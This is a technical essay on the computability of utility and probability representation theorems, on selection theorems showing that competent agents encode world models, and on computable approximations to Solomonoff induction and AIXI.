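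The algorithm can avoid this by making two comparisons at once, one-third and two-thirds of the way along the remaining interval. At most one of them can be a tie, so the other will eventually give an answer and remove at least a third of the interval. The first two comparisons are between the bicycle and a 1/3 chance of the car, and between the bicycle and a 2/3 chance. If the algorithm first finds that the bicycle is better than a 1/3 chance, it next tries 5/9 and 7/9. After 12 rounds the interval is less than 0.01 wide. If the comparisons have then narrowed the bicycle's value to between 0.62 and 0.63, the algorithm can predict that the agent prefers a 90% chance of the bicycle to a 50% chance of the car.

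The method works because only one value of α makes the agent indifferent. Strict preferences rule out every other value in finite time, and if an effectively closed set has exactly one member, that member is computable.

The algorithm can handle an agent that is indifferent between all three prizes, even though no strict preference ever appears to fix the scale. Until it finds a strict preference, it can output that every utility is within 2⁻ⁿ of zero. If it finds one later, it can set the scale small enough to fit its earlier outputs.

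### Infinitely many outcomes

*A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* (Lopez-Wild, 2024) extends this to infinitely many outcomes, such as all amounts of money, and to all probability distributions over them. Economists often use such distributions, including normal distributions.

In this theorem, a simple gamble gives fractional probabilities to finitely many outcomes from a fixed list that comes arbitrarily close to every outcome. Lopez-Wild calls a preference relation computable continuous if it meets two conditions. First, strict preferences must still hold after any small enough change to the gambles. Second, for every simple gamble D, an algorithm must be able to list open sets that together contain exactly the gambles better than D, and do the same for those worse than D.

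To compute the utility of an outcome, the algorithm treats it as a gamble that gives this outcome for certain. If simple gambles R and S have utilities 0 and 1, the mixture (1 − q)R + qS has utility q for every fraction q between 0 and 1. For an outcome between R and S, the algorithm searches for a worse mixture and a better one whose utilities are close enough together. For an outcome better than S, it compares S with mixtures of R and the outcome. For example, if S is a bicycle, and a 5/8 chance of a car and otherwise R is as good as the bicycle, the car has utility 8/5.

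Conversely, Lopez-Wild proves that every computable utility function produces a computable continuous preference relation when the outcomes form a computably compact space. In such a space, an algorithm can take any list of open sets that covers the space and find a finite part of the list that already covers it. The algorithm can then find a bound on the utilities, which it uses to compute expected values.

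Lopez-Wild leaves open whether the theorem needs this assumption, but a bound on the utilities seems to be enough. If u always lies between −M and M for some whole number M, then M + u and M − u are never negative. An algorithm can approximate the expected values of both from below, which gives lower and upper estimates for the expected value of u. The algorithm doesn't have to find M, because some program has a suitable number written into it. The utilities must be bounded here, since otherwise some gambles would have infinite or undefined expected utility.

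Continuity also rules out some preferences that may seem reasonable. Suppose an agent cares only about whether it will ever push a button. If it hasn't pushed the button by a given step, it could still do so later, so no algorithm can compute this utility from longer and longer descriptions of the world. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* suggests that anyone who considers such preferences legitimate has a reason to stop treating utility as a computable function of worlds.

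### Debreu's theorem and consumer choice

Economists also use utility functions for choices that involve no chance. Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that every continuous preference relation over bundles of goods has a continuous utility function. *A recursive counterexample to Debreu's theorem* (Bridges and Richman, 1991) gives a counterexample in computable mathematics ("recursive" is an older word for computable). But *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand* (Richter and Wong, 1996) proves that every computable preference relation has a computable utility function, and that every computable utility function gives a computable preference relation.

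Richter and Wong's crucial assumption is that the preference relation is computable, meaning that an algorithm can take programs for two bundles and confirm that the first is strictly better whenever it is. Each bundle contains a computable quantity of each good. Any computable utility function provides such an algorithm. Conversely, if a preference relation over these bundles has no computable utility function, no algorithm can confirm all its strict preferences.

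For example, suppose a consumer's ideal amount of sugar is the sum over halting programs, and amounts closer to it are better. The preference is continuous, so Debreu's theorem applies. But an algorithm that could confirm every strict preference would confirm that 0.3 is better than 0.5 whenever the sum is below 0.4. Doing this for every pair of amounts would make the sum computable.

The standard proof of Debreu's theorem requires deciding whether two bundles are equally good, a step that Richter and Wong avoid. They list bundles with fractional quantities, no two of them equally good, and assign them fractions between 0 and 1, with larger fractions for better bundles. To find the utility of another bundle, the algorithm searches for listed bundles that are better and worse than this one, until it finds one of each whose fractions are close together.

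Even with a computable utility function, a consumer may have no computable best choice within a budget. Richter and Wong show that a computable best choice exists if any mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of them. If there is exactly one best bundle, an algorithm can approximate it to any desired precision. If there is more than one, all mixtures of them are also best, and in one of these mixtures the quantity of some good is a rational number. We can fix that quantity and repeat the argument with one good fewer. The proof doesn't need an algorithm for deciding which case applies, because the claim is only that a computable best bundle exists.

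The result does not extend to whole economies. *Non-computability of competitive equilibrium* (Wong and Richter, 1999) describes an exchange economy that has no computable competitive equilibrium even though all its components are computable.

### From comparative judgements to probabilities

Representation theorems for belief start from judgements such as "rain is at least as likely as snow". Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Qualitative Probability*, gives an algorithm that turns such judgements into probabilities. The agent must be able to compare any two events, and its comparisons must be transitive. The impossible event must be the least likely and the certain event the most likely. There are three further assumptions:

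- Additivity: if A₁ is no more likely than B₁, A₂ is no more likely than B₂, and B₁ and B₂ can't both happen, then "A₁ or A₂" is no more likely than "B₁ or B₂". If either comparison is strict, so is the result.
- Monotone continuity: if each event in a growing sequence is no more likely than B, then neither is the union of the whole sequence.
- Atomlessness: every event more likely than the impossible one contains a less likely event that is still more likely than the impossible one.

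In 1964, Villegas proved that exactly one probability measure fits such judgements. Without atomlessness, many measures may fit. For example, if the only possibilities are rain and no rain, and rain is less likely, then rain could have any probability below 1/2.

Lopez-Wild's algorithm needs a countable list of basic events that it can combine using "and", "or" and "not", and it must be able to confirm every strict comparison between them. It divides the possibilities into two equally likely parts, then four, then eight and so on.

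The algorithm can't confirm that two parts are equally likely, so it builds them gradually by moving pieces of a remainder into them. At every step, each part stays less likely than the other part and the remainder combined. The remainder's probability falls by at least half each time, so the two parts are equally likely in the limit.

The algorithm estimates an event's probability by comparing the event with unions of these equal parts. At most one of the comparisons can be a tie, so the algorithm can stop when it has settled all but one. Suppose it uses 16 parts and finds that the event is more likely than five of them and less likely than seven, while the comparison with six is still running. The probability is then between 5/16 and 7/16.

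In *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) argue that computable probability is a good model of the beliefs of reasoners with limited computing power. Lopez-Wild's theorem gives conditions under which such a reasoner's judgements determine a computable probability measure. However, monotone continuity makes this measure countably additive, so probabilities add up over infinite sequences of disjoint events as well as finite collections.

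### Savage's theorem and the axiom of choice

In 1954, Leonard Savage derived both probability and utility from preferences. In his theory, an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Taking an umbrella, for example, means staying dry if it rains and carrying it needlessly if it's sunny. If an agent would rather win a prize when A happens than win the same prize when B happens, it considers A more likely.

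Savage's probability measure covers every set of states, but need only be finitely additive. Under one of his axioms, if one act is better than another, we can divide the states into finitely many parts such that changing either act's outcome on any one part doesn't reverse the preference. This axiom implies that each individual state has probability zero.

Whether such a measure can exist without the axiom of choice depends on the states. Suppose they are the whole numbers. Every finite set must have probability 0, and every set that leaves out only finitely many numbers must have probability 1. These assignments don't require the axiom of choice. We could give the even numbers probability 1/2, since that is their long-run share. But numbers with an odd number of digits have no long-run share, because their share is about 91% up to 999 and 9% up to 9,999, and it keeps swinging as the range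 grows. The measure must assign a value to every set like this, and all the values must add up correctly.

In 1970, Robert Solovay published a model of set theory without the full axiom of choice in which no such measure exists on all sets of whole numbers. His construction assumes that a certain very large infinite cardinal is consistent with the other axioms. Luc Lauwers later gave another proof that set theory without the axiom of choice can't establish that such a measure exists.

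If the states are instead the points of an interval, every set of states has a length in Solovay's model, and length is countably additive. The probability of a set can then be its share of the interval's length. With the axiom of choice, some sets have no length, but we can extend length to all sets if we require only finite additivity.

Bruno de Finetti proved a related theorem, that betting odds on some events can be extended to a finitely additive probability on all events if the odds don't allow a sure loss. Michael Nielsen showed that this theorem is equivalent to the Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard result about extending functions. The Hahn–Banach theorem also can't be proved without some use of the axiom of choice.

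### Can a merely finitely additive probability be computed?

In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild (2026) argues that no computable probability measure is finitely but not countably additive, because every computable function is continuous and continuity implies countable additivity.

Lopez-Wild illustrates this with a measure on all sets of whole numbers that gives finite sets probability 0 and the set of all whole numbers probability 1. Suppose a machine receives a set as an endless list of facts (it contains 1, it contains 2, and so on). If the set contains every whole number, the machine must eventually report a probability above 1/2. By then it has read only that the set contains, say, the numbers from 1 to 1,000. The finite set of just these numbers fits the same facts, so the machine would wrongly give it a probability above 1/2 too.

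But the same measure is computable in the ordinary sense when restricted to the finite sets and the sets with finite complements. It is only finitely additive, since every single number has probability 0 and all of them together have probability 1. Each of these sets has a finite code, such as "only 3 and 8" or "everything except 3 and 8", and a program can read the code and output 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The restricted measure therefore also passes the test in *Computable Qualitative Probability*, which requires only that the probabilities of basic events be computable.

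The example rules out this measure because the machine receives a set as facts about one number at a time. Lopez-Wild's general definition gives the machine more information. The description of a set must include every true fact of the form "it strictly contains B" or "B strictly contains it", where B is finite or has a finite complement. For the set of all whole numbers, one such fact is that it strictly contains the set of every number except 1. No finite set has this property, so the machine can safely output 1. For a finite set, the machine will eventually read that a larger finite set contains it, and can output 0.

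The measure is therefore a counterexample to the theorem as stated. The proof wrongly assumes that the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on converge to the set of all whole numbers under this definition. They don't, because none of them contains every number except 1. The claim does hold for measures on all sets of whole numbers. No finite description of this kind separates the even numbers, for example, from every finite set and every set with a finite complement.

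### De Finetti's lottery

De Finetti defended finite additivity with a lottery in which every whole number is equally likely to win. Countable additivity rules out such a lottery, because the probabilities would add up to 0 if each were 0, and to infinity if each were the same positive number. De Finetti thought a rational person could believe in this lottery, so the theory should allow it.

Lopez-Wild replies that computable agents can't have merely finitely additive beliefs, so no norm of rationality can require such beliefs of them. Whether norms can apply to agents that can't meet them is a separate question. The reply works only if the agent must have an opinion on every set of numbers. A program can compute the probabilities in de Finetti's lottery if it considers only sets whose membership depends, with finitely many exceptions, on a number's remainder after division by some fixed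 number. For example, it gives the multiples of 3 probability 1/3 and each individual number probability 0.

A better objection concerns bets that always win but have an expected utility of 0. *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) points out that Savage's framework allows an event with positive probability to split into an infinite sequence of events with probability zero. Suppose a bet on de Finetti's lottery gives a utility of 1/n if number n wins. The first 1,000 numbers together have probability zero, and every other number gives less than 1/1000, so the expected utility is less than 1/1000. The same argument works for any cutoff, so the expected utility is 0. The agent is therefore indifferent between this bet and nothing, even though the bet is better whichever number wins.

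Countable additivity avoids this result. Many theorems about learning also rely on it, including Lévy's theorem that a Bayesian's estimates converge to the truth, although researchers have proved some restricted versions without it.

### A computable Savage theorem

Lopez-Wild suggests a computable version of Savage's theorem as the natural next step, but nobody seems to have published one as of December 2026. One possible approach is to combine the two existing algorithms in the order Savage's proof uses, with probabilities first and utilities second. An algorithm could use preferences between bets with the same prize to compute the probabilities of basic events. Acts with finitely many outcomes would then become gambles with known probabilities, and the algorithm could find utilities as in the bicycle example. But this would cover far fewer events than Savage's theorem, because an infinite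 state space has uncountably many sets of states, and they can't all have finite descriptions.

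## Do selection theorems deliver the world model they prove an agent must have?

An agent can satisfy the axioms of a representation theorem even if its beliefs are false. In 2021 John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, proposed a programme of theorems that start from performance instead. They would describe the structure agents will have if evolution, machine learning or a market favours those that do well. He called them selection theorems, though they are unrelated to measurable selection.

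Coherence arguments, the standard first example of selection theorems, show that unless an agent's choices fit some utility function, another strategy does better. Suppose an agent pays a dollar to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for juice, and a third to swap juice for tea. It ends up with the tea it started with and has lost three dollars.

This argument shows that the agent's strategy is dominated, but not that selection would remove it. LessWrong's *Selection Theorems*, an index of posts on the programme, notes that coherence theorems prove only that a better strategy exists, and that we would then expect it to be selected, all else being equal. But the agent loses nothing if nobody offers it those three swaps, and evolution or training must also be able to reach the better strategy.

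An agent whose choices depend on its own past can even avoid every such loss without having a single utility function. Suppose a committee of two makes a trade only if both members agree. Both prefer coffee with a biscuit to plain coffee, but one ranks tea first and the other ranks it last. The committee will trade plain coffee for coffee with a biscuit, but it won't trade tea for coffee with a biscuit or plain coffee for tea. No trade leaves either member worse off, but no utility function fits these choices, because tea would have to be at least as good as coffee with a biscuit but no better than plain coffee.

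### Description, recovery and use

The weakest conclusion a theorem can reach is that we can describe a good agent as if it had a certain structure. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that we may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts completely at random, though it need not have learned anything. The good regulator theorem (Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, 1970) has a similar weakness. Under the theorem, a controller's policy counts as a model of what it controls, even if the policy takes the same action in every state. Yet people often cite the theorem as proof that every good controller contains a model within it.

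A stronger result shows that an observer can recover true facts about the environment from the agent's choices. An even stronger one would show that some part of the agent holds these facts and that the agent uses that part to decide. The main theorems prove that an observer can recover such facts, and some also limit what an agent's memory can leave out.

### Causal models from agents that cope with change

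*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, which doesn't affect the facts it is about. Someone changes the environment, for example by fixing one variable at a chosen value, and tells the agent about the change. The agent's regret is the gap between its expected utility and the best possible. If its regret is zero after every such change and every random mixture of them, an observer can almost always reconstruct which variables cause which, and with what probabilities.

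The observer does this by finding the mixture at which the agent switches its decision. Suppose a mechanic bets on whether an engine has a fault, and the natural probability of a fault is p. We tell the mechanic that we will leave the engine alone with probability q and otherwise break it. The probability of a fault is now 1 − q(1 − p), and a good mechanic bets on a fault whenever this is above 1/2. If the bet switches at q = 5/8, then p must be 0.2.

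We can then repeat the test, but fit a new filter whenever we would have left the engine alone. If the bet now switches at q = 5/9, the probability of a fault with the filter is 0.1, half the risk without it. Because we fitted the filter ourselves, this reduction is a causal effect and not just a correlation.

The theorem requires the best decision to depend on the environment, and it has rare exceptions. For instance, a variable that changes a payoff's variance but not its average may have no effect on the best decision. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt tested the recovery method on simulated agents in 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables.

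The assumption is demanding because the agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model.

### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, the agent can see the current state, and every state is reachable from every other. A simple goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step, or eventually. A composite goal is to complete a sequence of simple goals, or any one of several such sequences. Its depth is the length of its longest sequence.

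An agent has failure rate δ up to depth N if, for every goal of depth at most N, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues assume the agent doesn't choose at random.

Suppose a robot's gripper lifts a cup with probability 0.35, but we don't know this probability. The robot must press one of two buttons and then try to lift the cup 20 times. It achieves its goal if it presses the left button and lifts the cup at most k times, or presses the right button and lifts it more than k times. Only attempts that use the same action in the same state count, so the robot can't fail on purpose.

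| k | Chance of at most k lifts | Chance of more than k lifts | Button if δ = 0 | Button if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.245 | 0.755 | Right | Right |
| 6 | 0.417 | 0.583 | Right | Either |
| 7 | 0.601 | 0.399 | Left | Either |
| 8 | 0.762 | 0.238 | Left | Left |

The algorithm raises k until the robot first presses left, subtracts 1/2 from that k, and divides by 20. A perfect robot switches at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 0.325. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate is between 0.275 and 0.375. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the estimate is between 0.175 and 0.475.

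For n attempts, which correspond to a goal of depth 2n + 1, Richens and colleagues prove that the choices determine p with an error of at most

√( p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ)) ).

The error goes to zero as n grows, for any fixed δ below 1. But with δ = 0.5, reducing it to 0.01 for this gripper takes about 4,550 attempts, which requires an agent competent at goals of depth 9,100.

An agent that pursues only goals for the next step may reveal nothing. It needs to know which action is most likely to reach the target, but not how likely. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, whatever the probabilities.

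The recovered model also contains less causal information than the one in Richens and Everitt's theorem. If two features of a state always change together, the transition probabilities generally don't show whether one causes the other. Coping with new environments therefore requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

### Experiments

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities:

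| Training steps | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduce error only until most of it comes from what the agent doesn't know. Agents at every level of training failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The algorithm still worked because their average failure rate was low.

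However, these agents were designed to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover such a model from choices alone, but provides no evidence about agents built without one.

### How many questions, and what kind of access

An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 50 attempts per goal, raising k one step at a time takes up to 50 questions per combination, or 100,000 in total. Repeatedly halving the range of k takes about six questions per combination, or 12,000 in total.

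The observer needs to see only the agent's first action for each goal, not its internal workings. But the observer must be able to return the agent to the same starting point for every question, and the agent must accept goals in this formal language. The observer must also already know the states and actions, because the algorithm finds only the probabilities that connect them.

The goals can also be enormous. The gripper goal, written out in full, lists every possible pattern of success and failure in 20 attempts, which is about a million patterns. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) avoids this with goals that offer only two sequences, such as 20 failures in a row or r successes in a row.

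With the gripper, a perfect robot prefers 8 successes in a row to 20 failures in a row, but prefers 20 failures to 9 successes. These preferences show that p is between about 0.346 and 0.365. The guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to log n/n, compared with 1/√n in the earlier bound. But 8 straight successes and 20 straight failures each happen only about once in 5,000 tries, so the theorem assumes that the agent chooses well between goals it will almost never achieve.

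### From goals to bets

Cifuentes also allows agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below 1/2. A robot that picks a button by tossing a coin succeeds half the time for every k, so its failure rate on these goals is never above 1/2, but its choices reveal nothing about the gripper.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, treats each choice of button as a bet. Suppose the better button wins with probability 1/2 + m, the other wins with probability 1/2 − m, and the agent presses the worse one with probability w. Its regret, as a fraction of the best possible success rate, is

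δ = 4mw / (1 + 2m).

When k = 8, for example, m is 0.262, so a regret of 0.069 means the robot presses the wrong button 10% of the time. Low regret forces the agent to be mostly right about lopsided bets but hardly constrains it on nearly even ones.

To estimate p, Nayebi adds up the agent's probabilities of pressing right for every k from 0 to n, subtracts 1/2, and divides by n. A robot that presses the wrong button 10% of the time at every k gives a sum of 7.7 and an estimate of 0.36. This method requires the agent's probabilities. An observer who sees only its choices has to reset the agent and ask each question many times.

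Nayebi's theorem limits only the average regret over these goals, which is a more realistic assumption than a limit on every goal. One version of its bound on the average error is

1.73/√n + 1.5 × (average regret),

plus a term of order 1/n. If the average regret is 0.04, the second part is 0.06, however deep the goals are. The agent might know nothing about a few of the transitions, and deeper goals wouldn't reveal this if its average regret stayed the same.

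### When the agent can't see the state

If the agent sees only part of the state, Nayebi replaces states with predictions about future observations. A test consists of a series of actions and a possible result, and the agent bets on whether the result will occur. Low average regret again means that when the odds clearly favour one side, the agent usually bets on that side.

But such bets may not reveal the probabilities. Suppose a hidden coin determines whether the agent will see 0 forever or 1 forever. The best bets are the same whether the chance of 0 is 60% or 90%.

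Nayebi therefore also lets the agent choose between betting on the result and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, much as comparisons with lotteries revealed the utility of a bicycle. Given ten lotteries with chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, a perfect agent turns down a share of them that is within 0.05 of the right probability. If the average regret is 0.01, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15.

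Cifuentes proves that an agent must know the true transition probabilities even if all states look the same to it. This result depends on goals that refer to the hidden states. After pressing a button, the agent can act at random until it has made enough attempts, and it may achieve the goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to observations, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal without knowing any of these probabilities.

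Nayebi also proves a result about memory. Suppose a robot stands in a corridor that looks the same every day and bets on whether a door around the corner is open. The door is open with probability 3/4 after one history and 1/4 after another. If the robot's memory is identical in both cases, it must place the same bet, and its average regret over the two is at least 1/3. Low regret on such pairs of histories therefore requires a memory that distinguishes one history from the other.

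The tests determine what the memory must contain. If the right bet changes with some hidden condition, the memory has to track that condition, but it need not record a difference that no test depends on. If two agents do well on the same tests and their memories keep only the distinctions the tests require, the memories differ at most in their labels.

### Does the agent use the model?

A robot could answer every question about the gripper from a short list of rules, pressing right for k up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. The algorithm would recover p from this list, even though the robot never predicts anything.

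Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They write that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it for planning, and they make no claim about what the agent knows in a deeper sense. They aim to recover the environment's real dynamics, which may differ from what the agent believes. The same algorithm recovers the agent's own model if we assume that the agent has one and acts nearly optimally according to it, but this assumes the model's existence instead of proving it.

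Researchers can look for evidence that a network uses its internal representation of the world by changing that representation and checking whether the network's behaviour changes to match. Richens and colleagues warn that this method can be circular as proof that the agent has a world model, because it assumes that the agent adapts well to interventions. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, that assumption already implies that the agent has a causal model.

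Nayebi's memory theorem does constrain the agent's internals, but a complete recording of everything the agent has seen would satisfy it. Richens and colleagues also conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is right if it means that the agent or its builder must acquire the information in a world model, but it doesn't follow that the agent must have a separate part that simulates the world.

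### A competent agent has to come first

These proofs are constructive in one direction, since they give an algorithm that produces a world model, with a known error bound, from a competent agent. But they assume the agent and don't show how to build one. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions, but this requires having the model first.

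The recovery algorithm also shows that some competent agents can't be computable. Suppose the gripper's chance of lifting the cup is an uncomputable number, the sum over halting programs. A perfect agent still exists, because for every k one of the buttons is at least as good as the other. But if a computable agent kept its failure rate below 0.9 at every depth, we could compute the sum to any accuracy by asking it about more and more attempts, so no computable agent can do this. Practice during the attempts wouldn't help, because the agent has to press a button before the first one. For any single depth, however, some computable agent is good enough, because it needs only finitely many digits of the gripper's chance, and these can be written into its program.

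## What is an approximation without an error bound worth?

Leike and Hutter require every ideal model of learning or agency to be at least limit computable. Such models are meant to show how to solve learning problems in theory, and they consider the answers "useless if they cannot be approximated in practice". Solomonoff's prior and a nearly optimal AIXI both meet this requirement.

Limit computability puts no bound on how long a procedure's guesses stay wrong. For example, a program could count the primes up to 2, 3, 4 and so on, compare each count with a standard estimate called the logarithmic integral, and halt when the count is higher. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the count exceeds the estimate at some point, so the program halts. But this doesn't happen anywhere below 10¹⁹, so the usual limit procedure for the halting problem would still be guessing "runs forever" after a billion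 billion comparisons.

In this case we have Littlewood's proof, but in general there is no computable bound on how late a program may halt. We could also replace the first trillion guesses of any limit procedure with random answers without changing its limit, as with the early prices of a logical inductor. Convergence alone therefore gives no reason to trust the current guess. Lopez-Wild concludes that if a machine may rewrite its output, the computation is useless, because nobody can ever be certain that what it has written so far will not change.

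An approximation without an error bound can still be useful when its estimates can only rise. Once an algorithm finds that M(x), the Solomonoff prior of x, is at least 3/8, further computation cannot overturn that bound, which means that M's total log loss on x is at most 1.42 bits. Researchers can use such bounds as benchmarks. But M's predictions are ratios of such values, so estimates of them can rise or fall.

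### Neth's dilemma

Solomonoff's theory faces two old objections, and Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that the usual replies to them conflict.

The first objection is that the prior depends on the choice of universal machine. The shortest program whose output begins with ten zeros may print zeros forever on one machine and switch to printing only ones after the tenth zero on another. The usual reply is that the choice stops mattering in the long run. Every Solomonoff prior dominates every other, so a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins applies to their normalised versions. It implies that, with probability one, the largest difference between the probabilities two such priors assign to any future event shrinks to zero as both are updated on the same data.

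The second objection is that nobody can compute the prior. The usual reply is to use a computable approximation, such as one that stops searching for programs after a fixed time.

However, by Putnam's argument, every computable probability measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different sequences. If they do, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem no longer applies. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved that if one prior gives positive probability to an event that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to polarisation, in which shared evidence drives the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event towards 1.

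Suppose one predictor treats every bit as a fair coin flip, and another gives half its weight to this hypothesis and half to "zeros forever". After ten zeros, the second predictor gives "zeros forever" a probability of 99.9%, while the first still gives it zero and always will. Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's prior in a loose sense, given a suitable universal machine and suitable limits, so both of these do.

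Neth considers two solutions. The first is to accept only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. These would converge, but they would all rule out some computable sequence in advance, and Solomonoff's theory was supposed to avoid such assumptions. The second is for an agent to hold a true Solomonoff prior and use the approximations only to report its probabilities. Neth replies that a physical agent can probably represent and act on only a computable prior, though this depends on what it means for an agent to have a prior.

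Spending more time on the estimates as data arrive doesn't help either, because any computable schedule still gives a computable predictor. The dilemma therefore seems sound. A usable predictor has to give up universality, so we need to know which sources it can still learn.

### Weighting programs by their speed

In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a computable alternative to Solomonoff's prior, called the speed prior, which gives less weight to slow programs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a variant,

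S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x),

where the sum runs over the programs p that print x, ℓ(p) is the length of p, and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes. A 10-bit program that takes 1,000 steps adds about one millionth to the sum. A 15-bit program that takes ten steps adds about three millionths, so it counts for more although it is longer.

Dividing each program's weight by its running time provides the error bound that M lacks. The programs that need more than t steps to print x add at most 1/t in total, so an algorithm can run every program for t steps and ignore those that have not printed x by then.

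In exchange, the guarantee covers fewer sources. Filan and colleagues assume that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute the source's probabilities up to a constant factor. If a predictor that knows the source has an expected loss of L over n symbols, their predictor loses at most 2D + 2√(LD) more, where D grows like log n rather than staying constant as it does for Solomonoff's prior. When a program prints the sequence in polynomial time, L is 0, so the number of errors grows at most like log n.

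We can still build a sequence that contradicts every prediction, but no polynomial-time program can print it, since the predictor would then make only about log n errors. This also means that the predictor itself can't run in polynomial time. The two speed priors compare as follows:

| | Schmidhuber's prior | Filan and colleagues' prior |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a k-bit program that takes t steps | About 4⁻ᵏ/t | 2⁻ᵏ/t |
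| Time to compute, at most | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
| Time on a sequence printed in polynomial time, at most | Polynomial | Exponential |
| Sources it provably learns | Polynomial-time sequences | Polynomial-time sequences and random sources |

### AIXI with limits

Hutter's AIXItl limits the agent's programs to l bits each, and to t steps before each action. Each program must output an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a certain length, and keeps only the programs with a proof that their estimates never exceed the true expected value under AIXI's mixture. Before each action, it runs the remaining programs and follows the one with the highest estimate. Without the proof requirement, a program could be chosen just by always outputting the highest possible estimate.

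AIXItl is therefore at least as good, by this measure, as any program within the limits whose estimates have a short enough proof. The guarantee does not cover programs that act well but whose estimates have no such proof. Each action also takes about t·2ˡ steps, which for l = 100 is about 10³⁰ times as long as running one program.

In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that ordinary computers could run. They tested it on tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man, among other problems. The agent replaces programs with context trees, which predict the next bit from the last few bits. There are 458,330 such trees of depth at most five, but an algorithm called context-tree weighting averages over all of them by updating only six nodes per bit. To choose actions, the agent samples possible futures instead of searching all of them.

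The averaging is exact, but it covers only sources with a short memory. Suppose a 1 appears after one zero, then after two zeros, then after three, and so on. A short program can print this sequence, but once the runs of zeros are longer than the depth of the deepest tree, the trees can't predict when the next 1 will come, because the recent bits they use are all zeros.

### Networks trained on random programs

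A neural network could learn to approximate Solomonoff's prior by training on the output of random programs. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Learning Universal Predictors*, using a programming language with seven instructions. They ran each program for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and kept up to 256 symbols of output. They trained five types of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences (500,000 rounds of 128). If a network could represent the target perfectly and training found the best solution, its predictions would converge to those of a normalised Solomonoff prior with the same limits on time and length.

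Nobody can compute the ideal loss, so the researchers calculated an upper bound for it. They removed unnecessary instructions from the program behind each sequence and used the prior probability of the shortened program. On 6,000 test sequences, every type of network had a lower loss than this bound without seeing the programs, and larger networks did better than smaller ones. But the bound is loose, so beating it doesn't show that the networks were close to the ideal.

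In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks on data from random context trees. Context-tree weighting is the best possible predictor for such data, so it served as an exact benchmark. The largest Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, matched it on sequences of 256 symbols. On sequences of 1,024 symbols the Transformers failed, while LSTMs, an older type that reads one symbol at a time, did best. The Transformers trained on random programs also did slightly better on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

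Grau-Moya and colleagues write that they can't guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) adds that low prediction loss doesn't show that a network weights programs by their length, as Solomonoff's prior does.

### What a known error would guarantee

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much a known approximation error can worsen predictions. Suppose a predictor's expected log loss on data from a universal mixture is at most η bits above the best possible. Averaged over all sources, using the mixture's weights, the approximation then adds at most 0.69η to the total squared error of the predictions. But for a single source with weight w, it can add an amount of order η/w. With η = 0.01 and w = 2⁻²⁰, the average increase is at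 most 0.007, while the increase for that source may be in the thousands.

To prove this, Li and Teng take an opening string that has probability 2⁻²⁰ under the mixture but is certain under one source. After this string, they replace the next 10,485 predictions with 50/50 guesses. Each guess adds at most one bit of loss and matters only if the string appears, so the expected loss rises by at most 0.01 bits. But on the source that always begins with this string, each guess has a squared error of 1/2, and the errors add up to about 5,240.

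Changing the universal machine can have a similar effect. If translating between two machines takes c extra bits, Li and Teng's bound multiplies η by up to 4ᶜ, which is about a million for c = 10.

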